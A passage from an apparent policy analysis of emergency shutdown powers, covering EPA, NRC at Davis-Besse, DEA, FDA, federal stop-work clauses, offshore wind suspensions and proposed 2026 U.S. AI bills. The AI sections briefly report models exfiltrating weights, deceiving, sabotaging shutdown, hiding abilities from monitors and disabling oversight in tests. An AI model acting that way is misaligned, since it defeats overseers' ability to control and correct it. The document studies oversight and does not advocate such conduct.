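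Keeping the refinery closed did not by itself make it safe. In June, as Limetree prepared for an extended shutdown, it planned to purge the remaining gas from its equipment, which would normally require a flare. EPA (2021) wrote to the company that it doubted the damaged flare could do this safely. The agency understood that no other flare at the refinery worked.

The order was due to lapse on 13 July, four days after the deadline for the company's plan. The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2021) pointed out that EPA might not finish reviewing the plan in four days, and that the order did not require the company to carry out the plan. Once the order lapsed, Limetree could have reopened without telling EPA. The government filed its lawsuit on 12 July, which automatically extended the order by 14 days and let the court extend it further.

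The Justice Department announced an agreement with the company alongside the lawsuit, and EPA says the two together "augmented and extended" its order. No judge had to decide whether EPA was right to issue the order in May. Limetree was already seeking bankruptcy protection when the suit was filed, and two companies jointly bought the refinery at auction late that year. EPA told them they might need a new permit before restarting it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Warns Of Permitting Hurdle For Troubled Refinery* (2022). A federal appeals court rejected that requirement in 2023.

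Limetree's money troubles make it hard to say how long EPA's order alone would have kept the refinery closed. But the time limit worked as Congress intended, since the government had to go to court by day 60 or lose the order. That is a stronger check than the FAA faces, because the FAA's emergency orders have no end date. The Superfund law does the opposite, letting EPA wait years to sue while fines for disobedience build up.

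## Regulators that had the power and held back

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must go to court within 60 days of issuing an emergency order, but it can choose whether to issue one. Most emergency powers are optional in this way, so officials who are unsure can wait. In November 2001, the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and cleared it with the agency's lawyers, but never sent it.

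### The unsent order at Davis-Besse

A reactor like the one at Davis-Besse has a bolted steel lid about six inches thick, called the vessel head. Dozens of metal tubes called nozzles pass through it, and most of them guide the rods that control the nuclear reaction. If a crack runs all the way around a nozzle, the nozzle can shoot out and let cooling water escape. In early 2001, operators found cracks of this kind at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August, the NRC questioned the owners of all 69 American reactors of the same general type. It wanted the 12 reactors at greatest risk to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait.

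By late November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an agreed date. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant would shut down to refuel anyway. The NRC's Inspector General set out the company's objections in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). An extra shutdown so close to the refuelling would be expensive and might strain Ohio's winter electricity supply. Specialised inspection crews and equipment were scarce, and inspectors would be exposed to extra radiation. FirstEnergy also relied on its earlier inspections, but its photographs of the vessel head were too poor to persuade the NRC.

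The staff had strong reasons to expect cracks. Inspections at six other reactors from the same manufacturer had all found cracked nozzles, and at three of them cracks ran around a nozzle. FirstEnergy itself estimated that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office forwarded a draft order requiring a shutdown by 31 December. He wrote in the covering memo that without the inspections the agency could not assure "adequate protection" of the public.

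The draft reached the commissioners on 21 November. About six days later, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about it and asked what the company could offer instead. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler to slow any cracking, and assign an operator to respond if a nozzle failed.

On 28 November, 12 to 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. Three of them wanted to issue the order. In the second vote, staff considered only whether a nozzle was likely to come off before 16 February, and everyone thought it unlikely. The director dropped the order the next day.

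FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February as agreed and found cracks in five nozzles, within the range the staff had predicted. In March it also found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel vessel head, which the staff had not predicted. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through the cracks and eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the water. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). It held, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

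The delay did not cause the cavity, which had probably been growing for years. NRC (2004) pointed out in its reply to GAO that a shutdown on 31 December would have uncovered the same corrosion. But the reactor ran for almost seven more weeks with damage that nobody at the NRC knew about.

### What the staff thought they had to prove

Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through this part of the reactor and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours if anyone found a leak. Nobody had found one, because the reactor could not be inspected properly while it was running. Many NRC staff told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the NRC could get that proof only by shutting down the plant.

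The law did not require that much. The draft order relied on a potentially hazardous condition, not a violation, and even an immediately effective order needs only adequate evidence. Cracks in six out of six similar reactors would probably have met that standard.

NRC chairman Richard Meserve rejected the Inspector General's finding about absolute proof in his reply for the commissioners, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He wrote that the Inspector General had confused two legal grounds, since the staff would have needed a known leak to allege a licence violation but not to allege a hazard. He had no doubt that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date.

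Meserve described the law correctly, but some of his staff seem to have applied it differently. The director told the Inspector General that he lacked a regulatory basis for the order, even though his own memo called continued operation past December "unacceptable". No one else the Inspector General interviewed doubted the regulatory basis.

Steven Long, a risk analyst who voted for the order, thought that managers had asked the wrong legal question. In a memo to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003), he argued that an order to inspect is a demand for information, so it should need less proof than an accusation that the owner has broken its licence. Otherwise an agency would need the results of an inspection before it could require one.

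The staff had also made the order harder to defend by choosing a convenient deadline. They picked 31 December to give owners five months to book crews and plan shutdowns. When the commissioners' assistants asked why 5 January would be more dangerous, the staff had no good answer. A regulator that set a date for stopping a training run would face the same question, because risk seldom rises sharply on a particular day.

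### How dangerous were seven weeks?

The NRC estimated a 1-in-50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and release coolant, and a 1-in-370 chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core. Multiplying these gives a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC put the added chance of core damage between 31 December and 16 February at roughly 1 in 200,000.

GAO objected that the NRC generally refuses licence changes that add more than 1 in 100,000 to the annual risk. NRC answered that the annual figure assumed a full year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. It said that seven weeks of extra risk, averaged over the year, fell within its guidelines.

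GAO also cited NRC guidance on relaxing safety requirements, under which an added chance above 1 in 2 million is unacceptable. The NRC's figure for the seven weeks was ten times that. A short exposure is less dangerous than a long one, and officials told GAO that they had tolerated much higher temporary risks at other plants, but they had not recorded their reasons at the time.

Long had deeper objections. He wrote that the NRC could not have justified the previous 150 days by the method it used to justify the last 47, so it should never have let owners wait until 31 December. He also calculated that the reactors would pass the test even if two of the 69 lost a nozzle every year. The average added risk would be 2/69 times 1/370, or about 1 in 13,000, and the NRC appeared to tolerate at least 1 in 10,000.

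The estimate also covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles, because FirstEnergy assumed that nozzles near the centre of the head could not fail in this way. The four it left out included the one later found to have a crack running round it and the two with corroded steel beside them.

### How cost entered the decision

Cost influenced the NRC from the start. The staff chose the December deadline partly to spare owners an expensive shutdown, and one of the agency's formal goals was to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden. The director said he considered an owner's costs only where safety allowed a choice. A manager wrote in an email that it would be "clearly punitive" to close a plant and leave it waiting a month for inspection equipment. The Inspector General concluded that the wish to limit FirstEnergy's losses had "in large part" driven the delay.

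Meserve said this finding was wrong. He wrote that the NRC had not traded safety for money, because the experts had all agreed that there was no significant safety concern. The inspection then confirmed their predictions about the cracks. He thought it unfair to judge them by corrosion they had not known about.

He was right about the corrosion, at least judging by what the staff knew in November. His claim of unanimity is much weaker. Long had agreed only that a nozzle would probably stay in place, and he denied that this meant there was no significant safety concern. He also recalled that managers outnumbered technical reviewers at the meeting and that the first vote had split between the two groups, with the reviewers in favour of the order.

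GAO could not settle the argument about cost because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting. GAO also did not say that the final decision was wrong. But the sequence of events supports the Inspector General. The NRC invited an offer from FirstEnergy after drafting the order, then accepted it within two days without a written analysis of how much safer it would make the plant. One official called the proposed measures "window dressing". The NRC later learned that the operator supposedly dedicated to emergencies would have other duties, although FirstEnergy and the agency eventually reached an understanding.

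### Opioids and the meaning of "imminent"

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the distributors, pharmacies and doctors that handle prescription opioids. Under section 824(d) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, it can suspend a registration before any hearing if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. The suspension lasts until the case and any court review end, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it.

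The DEA issued 65 of these orders in fiscal year 2011 and only nine in fiscal year 2014, according to figures The Washington Post published in 2016. The totals include pharmacies and doctors as well as distributors, so part of the fall may reflect the closure of Florida's "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions to almost anyone. But opioid deaths kept rising. In 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond to the epidemic and had made too little use of its strongest enforcement tools, including these suspensions.

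In April 2016 Congress defined imminent danger for the first time, in the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, as a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse if the DEA does not suspend the registration. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued in a 2017 law review article with Katherine Legel that the definition made it "all but logically impossible" to suspend a drug company. A distributor's pills pass through a pharmacy and often several other people before they harm anyone, so it is hard to show that one warehouse poses an immediate threat.

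The law's defenders said companies needed a clear standard and patients in pain needed a reliable supply. Senator Orrin Hatch, who negotiated the final text, said the DEA and the Justice Department had helped draft it and could have objected. Both houses passed the law without a recorded vote. The definition also counts drug abuse as a harm, and abuse is easier to foresee than a particular death.

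The law cannot have caused the original decline, because most of the fall came at least two years before Congress passed it. Investigators told the Post that DEA lawyers had begun demanding stronger evidence and holding up cases around 2013. The law could still have kept the number of orders low afterwards. The campaign for it may also have made officials cautious earlier, since the House passed a version in 2014.

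Congress could have chosen a definition better suited to slow-moving harm. Under pipeline law, for instance, whether a hazard is imminent depends on how long a formal proceeding would take. Under that test, the DEA could have considered how many pills a warehouse would ship during a year of hearings.

### When the country needs the product

Abbott voluntarily recalled infant formula from its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, in February 2022 and stopped production there, so the FDA did not have to use its mandatory recall power. Several babies who had consumed formula from the plant had fallen ill with *Cronobacter*, a dangerous bacterium, and FDA inspectors had found the bacterium in the factory. Abbott said nobody had proved its formula caused the illnesses.

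Abbott supplied about 40% of the infant formula sold in the United States. Supply chains were already strained, and the closure turned scattered shortages into a national one. By May many parents could not find formula. Some children with rare metabolic disorders depended on special products made at Sturgis. The government flew in formula from abroad and relaxed its rules for foreign manufacturers. Abbott restarted the plant in early June under a court-approved agreement with the FDA, but flooding closed it again within days.

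A former employee sent the FDA a complaint about the infant formula factory in October 2021, but inspectors did not arrive until the end of January. FDA officials blamed problems in their mailroom and COVID-19 cases at the plant, and Commissioner Robert Califf admitted to Congress that the response had been too slow. These facts suggest that the FDA did not delay out of fear of a shortage. Dependence on the factory mattered more once it had closed, when every extra week of repairs left parents searching for formula.

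### Separating the causes

Uncertainty about the facts can be a good reason to wait, but only when better evidence is on its way. FAA managers gave uncertainty as their reason for not grounding the 737 MAX immediately after the second crash. At Davis-Besse, the NRC staff had little doubt that there were cracks, but they did not know how large the cracks were. Waiting could not tell them, because no one could measure the cracks without shutting down the reactor.

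Fear of losing in court is a separate problem, because it can stop officials who are convinced of the danger. One senior NRC official told the Inspector General that litigation was so burdensome that the agency tried to position itself for a "guaranteed win". At Davis-Besse there would probably have been no lawsuit. FirstEnergy's president said he had told the director that he would close the plant before 31 December if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced. A telephone call would have been enough. The director confirmed that the company had offered to shut down voluntarily.

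In 2012 a federal judge refused to block the DEA's suspension of a Florida warehouse owned by Cardinal Health, one of the largest drug distributors. The agency grew more cautious after that victory, so defeats in court were probably not the main reason for its caution. But in 2018 another judge temporarily blocked the DEA's suspension of the distributor Morris & Dickson, and the agency withdrew the order.

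The more businesses share a defect, the more supply the public would lose if a regulator shut them all down. Ohio could probably have managed without one reactor for a few weeks. But after the discovery of corrosion at Davis-Besse, the Energy Department worried that other reactors might have serious corrosion too. Nuclear Engineering International quoted energy undersecretary Robert Card on the prospect of losing half the country's reactors for six months: "It can't be done." An official who believes that has a strong incentive not to look for a common fault. Halting a training run would put less of this pressure on a regulator, since customers could keep using the models the developer had already released.

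Companies can put pressure on regulators through arguments about supply or through direct access to officials. FirstEnergy's president could speak to the director about the cost of a shutdown, while people living near the plant had no comparable opportunity. Drug distributors lobbied to change the law. Industry pressure is hard to separate from legitimate advice, because a regulator has to ask a company what effect an order would have.

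There is less direct evidence that officials feared blame for a false alarm, though one told the Inspector General that the staff had considered how much FirstEnergy would lose, particularly if the inspection found no cracks. But officials had an incentive to avoid one. If nine shutdowns in ten find nothing, an official who orders ten will be publicly wrong nine times, even if the tenth prevents a disaster. The NRC's staff also had few precedents. GAO counted one enforcement order closing a working plant in the agency's 28 years, at Peach Bottom, although that count leaves out the five reactors shut down in 1979.

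### Remedies and their limits

A mandatory trigger takes the decision away from a nervous official. Davis-Besse's licence already contained one, the 30-hour shutdown rule, but it applied only after someone had found a leak, so an owner that did not look for leaks could keep the plant running. A better trigger would require the plant to stop on a fixed date unless it had passed an inspection.

Strict inspection rules can also change what companies choose to do. According to the NRC, French regulators required such thorough nozzle checks that plant operators found it more economical to replace the vessel heads. The NRC has required more extensive inspections since February 2003. An automatic rule will sometimes stop a safe plant, but officials no longer have to prove that a shutdown on 5 January is worse than one on 31 December.

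Smaller orders would help where a complete shutdown seems too drastic. Long's order to inspect, for example, would have produced the missing evidence. The DEA can limit a suspension to a single drug, which would let a distributor keep supplying other medicines. But a regulator may accept a weak measure in place of a necessary one. FirstEnergy's promise to lower the reactor's temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit allowed the NRC to say it had obtained something, but the agency had not calculated how much the change would slow the cracking.

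GAO wanted NRC to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant, including how to weigh each safety factor and judge the quality of the evidence. NRC refused, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of situations and that senior managers should decide the unusual ones. That keeps some useful flexibility, but Davis-Besse was an unusual case, and the managers had exercised their discretion poorly there.

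The NRC accepted that it should have written down its reasons sooner. It had promised FirstEnergy an explanation in December 2001 but sent one a year later, after the inspection had confirmed its predictions about the cracks and made the decision much easier to defend. If the NRC had written down its reasons when it made the decision, they would have shown whether anyone had analysed the company's offer.

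Outsiders can sometimes force an agency to explain itself. Under section 2.206 of the NRC's rules, anyone can petition for enforcement action, and the agency must give written reasons if it refuses. Congressman Dennis Kucinich petitioned the NRC in February 2003 to immediately revoke FirstEnergy's licence for Davis-Besse, and the agency formally answered him in *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2003). But a petition helps only people who already know about the danger. Congress could instead require an agency to publish its reasons whenever it drafts an emergency order and then drops it. Officials might then draft fewer orders, so the duty would work better if it began when technical staff first recommend an order in writing.

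## Stop-work orders in government contracts

A stop-work order lets a government official pause work under a contract without finding that the work is dangerous. In return, the government adjusts the contract's price and schedule, so it usually pays for the delay. The official therefore worries about the government's costs, whereas NRC staff worried about the owner's losses when the agency considered closing Davis-Besse. The order cannot stop work that a company pays for itself.

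### How the clause works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, supplies standard clauses for agencies to put in their contracts. One of these, *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989), lets a contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, order the contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work without first holding a hearing. The contractor must comply immediately and take all reasonable steps to keep its costs down during the pause.

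The order lasts up to 90 days, or less if the contract sets a shorter limit. Before it expires, the contracting officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work. If the officer does neither, the order expires and the contractor must resume work. Termination can be for default, if the contractor has failed to perform, or for the government's convenience, which requires no fault.

A stop-work order can be extended only if the contractor agrees, so its time limit is firmer than the 30-day limits for railways and pipelines, where the Secretary of Transportation, acting alone, can keep an order in force for longer. But the clause does not expressly forbid a second order on the same facts, a practice that *Sloan* ended for trading suspensions.

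The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 42.13* tells contracting officers when to use stop-work orders. Its example reasons are advances in technology, engineering breakthroughs and changes to a programme. It doesn't mention danger, but an officer could also stop work over a safety concern because the list is not exhaustive. Someone more senior must approve the order. The officer should generally use one only while the government still has a decision to make and cannot negotiate a pause with the contractor.

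Soon after issuing the order, the officer should discuss it with the contractor and change it if necessary. This provides only modest review after the fact, because the reviewer is the official who stopped the work. But a contractor has less reason than a grounded airline to complain about the lack of a hearing, because the contractor accepted the stop-work clause when it signed the contract.

### The clause after the FAR overhaul

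The government began rewriting the FAR in 2025, but the edition of 13 March 2026 kept the stop-work clause's number and August 1989 wording. Agencies have also adopted a new version of Part 42, which covers contract administration and contains the guidance on stop-work orders. The Department of Commerce (2025) told its contracting officers to use it from 15 January 2026. The new version has 13 subparts instead of 17, but Commerce listed only one revised clause, on penalties for unallowable costs, and no deleted ones.

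The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, switched to the new Part 42 on 16 March under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026). Some sections have moved, so the guidance on stop-work orders may no longer be numbered 42.13.

The permanent rules are still to come. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, a law-firm alert by Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore, reports that four of the 12 planned rules have been proposed. According to the alert, one of the four would have the council that writes the FAR periodically ask the public whether clauses not required by statute or executive order should expire. The stop-work clause could be reviewed this way, but it would stay in force unless the council removed it by a further rule.

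### A 60-day pause, worked through

Suppose an agency has a fixed-price contract with an AI developer to adapt a model for analysing satellite images. The contracting officer stops the work for 60 days while the agency decides whether it still wants the model, then cancels the stop-work order.

The developer has 40 people on the project, each costing $1,000 a day, and has reserved computing at $50,000 a day. For the first ten days, all the people and computing are idle. The developer then moves 30 people and half the computing to other projects. Bringing them back at the end costs $150,000.

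| Cost | If everything stays idle | If the developer finds other uses after day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 × $40,000 = $2.4 million | 10 × $40,000 + 50 × $10,000 = $0.9 million |
| Reserved computing | 60 × $50,000 = $3 million | 10 × $50,000 + 50 × $25,000 = $1.75 million |
| Restarting | None | $0.15 million |
| Total | $5.4 million | $2.8 million |

The developer can ask for $2.8 million on top of the contract price. If it needs another ten days to get back to full speed, it can also ask to deliver 70 days late. It must normally claim within 30 days of the end of the pause. If the developer had left everything idle, it would have spent $5.4 million, and the contracting officer could have refused to pay any costs the developer could reasonably have avoided.

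The costs must also be attributable to this contract. If the reserved chips also served the developer's commercial customers, the government would owe only a share of their cost. It would owe nothing for delays to the developer's other products.

If the agency terminates the work instead of restarting it, the developer still recovers the reasonable costs of the pause, even if the agency terminated because the developer defaulted. The rules are less generous to construction companies. An agency can suspend their work for a reasonable period, and they can claim extra costs, without profit, only if the suspension is unreasonable.

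### What the order cannot reach

A stop-work order covers only the work that the contract calls for. If the same developer is training its next general model with its own money, the contracting officer can stop the satellite project but has no authority over the training run, even if both use the same chips. The order might even speed up the run, because the developer has to find other uses for its idle staff and computing and could move them to the run.

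Many contracts may not contain the clause, because contracting officers can choose whether to include it in negotiated contracts for supplies, services or research. The Defense Department also buys AI through "other transactions", agreements that the FAR generally does not govern. These agreements let officials stop work only if the two sides included a term allowing it.

An agency could try to negotiate a broader clause that would let it pause a developer's private training runs in exchange for payment. But developers could refuse the contract, and those most worried about a pause would be the most likely to refuse.

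### What S. 4656 would add

A Senate bill would use military contracts to get information about dangerous models. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would require the Defense Department's AI contracts to include a clause obliging developers of frontier models to report certain incidents. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

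A developer would have 72 hours from discovery to report a theft of model weights, an attempt by a model to copy its own weights out of the company, a foreign adversary's attempt to break in, or tampering with training data or checkpoints. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour that it had not already disclosed. Such behaviour includes deception, unauthorised autonomous action and a material increase in the ability to automate research on more powerful AI. The Secretary of Defense would have to notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report.

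The bill covers any "other agreement" for supplying AI to the department, so it would probably apply to other transactions. It would require the department to add the clause to existing contracts within 90 days of enactment. The duty to report covers incidents involving any AI model that the contractor has developed or trained, and is not expressly limited to the model the department is buying, so it could include a model in a privately funded training run.

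S. 4656 would not require a developer to pause anything after an incident. The developer would have to report what it had done to contain the problem, but it could truthfully answer that it had done nothing and was still training the model. The contracting officer would receive a copy and could issue a stop-work order if the contract allowed one, but the order would cover only the government's own project. The bill also calls for officials who can pause or shut down the military's high-consequence AI systems, a power that concerns the military's use of AI, not the training of AI models.

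The reports could still make it easier to stop a run under another law. Regulators often learn about a danger late, as the CPSC did with Peloton's treadmill, and a 72-hour deadline would give officials evidence while the run was still going.

### The offshore wind suspensions

News reports also use "stop-work order" for the orders that halted offshore wind farms in 2025, but those orders did not involve government purchasing. Private developers were building the wind farms in federal waters under Interior Department leases. There was no contract price to adjust, so the developers bore the cost of the delay.

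In August 2025 the Trump administration halted work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island, over unspecified national security concerns. Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume in September, according to *UPDATED* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 22 December, the Interior Department suspended all five large wind farms under construction in federal waters, including Revolution Wind. The department cited classified Defense Department reports and mentioned radar interference, but gave no further details.

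All five developers sued, arguing that the orders were arbitrary. Each won a preliminary injunction, which let construction continue during the lawsuit. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Offshore Wind* (2026) lists the rulings and their dates.

| Wind farm | Injunction | Days after the order | Reported loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | 12 January 2026 | 21 | About $1.44 million |
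| Empire Wind 1 | 15 January | 24 | Not reported |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | 16 January | 25 | More than $5 million |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | 27 January | 36 | Not reported |
| Sunrise Wind | 2 February | 42 | More than $1 million |

The figure for Revolution Wind comes from its lawyer, as reported in Newsmax's *D.C. Judge Blocks Trump Order Halting Wind Farm Project* (2026). *Trump's attempts to kill offshore wind aren't working* (Nilsen, 2026) took the other two from court filings. At these rates, the three projects lost nearly $200 million before the injunctions. The developers had reason to give high figures, but even half that total would be a large loss from orders that no judge had yet examined.

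A few weeks' delay could also have cost much more than the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. Revolution Wind needed at least 41 days to install its last seven turbines, and its specialised ship had to leave by 22 February. The injunction came exactly 41 days before that date. Sunrise Wind risked losing a ship on 6 February, and Lamberth thought losing it would cause a "cascade of delays", according to Offshore's *US district court judge rules that Sunrise Wind can resume construction* (2026).

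Lamberth accepted that the government could suspend a project for national security, but only in an emergency, and only if it showed a specific harm that only a complete stop could prevent. He read the classified report, which the developers had not seen, and suggested that the concerns were less serious than the government claimed. Officials had received the information in November and waited about a month to act. They did not explain how stopping construction would reduce the risk. The Defense Department had reviewed the projects before the government approved them.

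Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that some judges suggested the government was not making its security claim in good faith. Lamberth pointed to officials' public hostility to wind power. But the rulings were preliminary, and as of early February the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic also cited national security without disclosing the underlying facts. Lamberth's rulings show that a judge can test a classified claim within weeks. But Anthropic would have struggled to make the wind developers' main argument, because Congress exempted export controls from the law that lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions.

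### Would paying for a pause make officials readier to act?

If compensation kept the cost of a false alarm low, an official could order a pause on weaker evidence without fear of ruining the company. The company would also have less reason to fight the order or hide test results that might lead to one.

Someone would still have to pay for a pause. If a developer's private training run used computing worth $5 million a day, a 60-day pause would cost up to $300 million in idle computing alone. An official who had to find that much in the agency's own budget might demand far more than adequate evidence before ordering a pause, or settle for a weak promise from the developer. Congress could pay from a central fund instead, so that the agency would not have to choose between a pause and its other work.

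The wind suspensions are the best argument for making the government pay for the losses its stop-work orders cause. The Interior Department halted five projects at once, and the developers lost millions of dollars a day. If the department had expected to compensate them, it would have had more reason to ask whether changes to the radar or the turbines could solve the problem. But officials would have been spending public money, and an administration determined to stop wind power might have been willing to spend it. The courts ended the suspensions within six weeks, and a compensation claim would probably have taken much longer.

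Companies could abuse compensation too. A developer that already planned to pause its run for repairs could claim compensation for the pause if an order arrived. It might also take fewer precautions if the public would cover the cost of stopping. The stop-work clause limits inflated claims by requiring the contractor to minimise its costs. Officials can also check a contractor's claim against an agreed price and schedule, which a private training run doesn't have.

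Congress could have the government pay companies only for orders that a reviewer outside the agency finds unjustified. If ten pauses cost $2.8 million each and two were found unjustified, the government would pay $5.6 million instead of $28 million. This would compensate companies for the government's errors without paying them to stop dangerous work. But a developer that knew its run was dangerous would expect no payment, so it would have as much reason to conceal the evidence as it would without any compensation scheme.

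## Two House bills that would create emergency orders for AI

A stop-work order cannot halt a training run that a developer pays for itself. Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would give federal officials emergency powers over AI companies whether or not they hold a government contract. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security make a company slow or shut down an AI system after something has gone wrong.

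The table compares the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Part | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | A "covered incident" that has already occurred outside testing |
| Evidence required | Adequate evidence at the hearing; a written finding with facts and reasons for a final order | No stated standard |
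| Scope | All or part of one developer's development, deployment or internal use of named models | Action proportionate to the incident, such as cutting off users or shutting the system down |
| Stay | None automatic; a court can suspend a final order but not a provisional one | A petition to the department does not suspend the order; the bill is silent on court stays |
| Duration cap | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, which the Secretary can renew | None |
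| Reviewer and timetable | The Commerce Department, within 30 days of a request; a federal trial court in Washington after a final order | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), within five days of a petition; the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days of the order |
| Remedy | The order ends; no compensation | The order ends if the department or the court withdraws it; no compensation |

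### A risk or an incident

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must help someone develop or release a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

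Under this definition, almost any catastrophic risk might count as imminent, because a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. Pipeline regulators, by contrast, must ask whether serious harm is likely to occur before a formal proceeding could finish. A judge might read the FRONTIER Act more narrowly, since otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing, but Congress could avoid this dispute by adopting the pipeline test.

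The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from storing a model, but the Secretary can act only against development, deployment or internal use. If a developer stopped training a dangerous model but left the checkpoints on badly protected servers, the Secretary might have no activity to suspend.

A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Such a referral could serve the same purpose as the indictment in *Mallen*, but the Secretary could issue an order without a referral.

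Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS must wait for one of four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

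The last two could include minor mishaps. A coding assistant that ignores an instruction in order to finish a task has arguably pursued an unintended goal, even if nobody is hurt. The requirement that action be proportionate should prevent DHS from shutting down an entire system over such a mishap.

None of the four covers a danger that officials can foresee but that has not yet led to an incident. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for empowering the government when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, and evidence of a credible risk matters only to the shutdown tools that DHS could require companies to maintain.

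The bill probably would not have helped with the problems behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, although Lieu's office also says that it addresses them. A jailbreak counts only if it leads to one of the four incidents on the bill's list. The bill also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were newly released and had earned nothing in 2025, so they would not have met that threshold unless officials treated a new model as the same technology as its predecessor. DHS could change the revenue threshold by rule, but not the list of incidents.

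The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose, since developers would have a reason to test less if a bad result could lead to a shutdown. But dangers often first appear in tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute supported the bill partly because advanced models had tried to disable their own oversight in controlled tests, yet the bill would not let DHS issue an order over behaviour seen only in such tests. The FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion for emergency orders.

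### Whether either bill reaches a training run

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers development, so the Secretary of Commerce could use it to stop training. The Secretary could also suspend only reinforcement learning on hacking tasks and let the rest of a run continue, or allow training to resume once the developer had put specified security measures in place.

The definitions make this power less certain than the sponsors probably intended. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. Suppose a developer starts a 100-day run that will use 5 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate. The model crosses the threshold on day 20. Until then, the developer could argue that no frontier model exists. Even afterwards, it could argue that nobody has used the unfinished model in commerce.

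The Secretary would reply that a company can develop a frontier model only by training a model that is not yet one. The definition of a frontier developer supports this, because it includes a company that has only begun training. The Secretary has the better argument, but a developer facing a long suspension would have good reason to challenge it. There is no such doubt about further training of a model that is already past the threshold and in use, because the bill counts the original and later computing together.

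The AI Kill Switch Act would seldom apply to a training run. It covers companies that offer a system to third parties, and a model still in its first training run has no outside users and no revenue from the previous year. The powers it lists are also aimed at finished systems. DHS could order a company to stop inference (the process by which a trained model produces answers), suspend particular accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down. DHS could order other steps too, but only for a system that the bill covers.

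DHS might be able to stop one kind of training run. Suppose a developer earned $600 million from a model last year and is now giving the same model more reinforcement learning, during which it interferes with an instruction to shut it down. If DHS ordered the company to stop inference, the run would stop too, because reinforcement learning uses inference to have the model attempt each task. The developer would object that constant scoring makes the training a form of "structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

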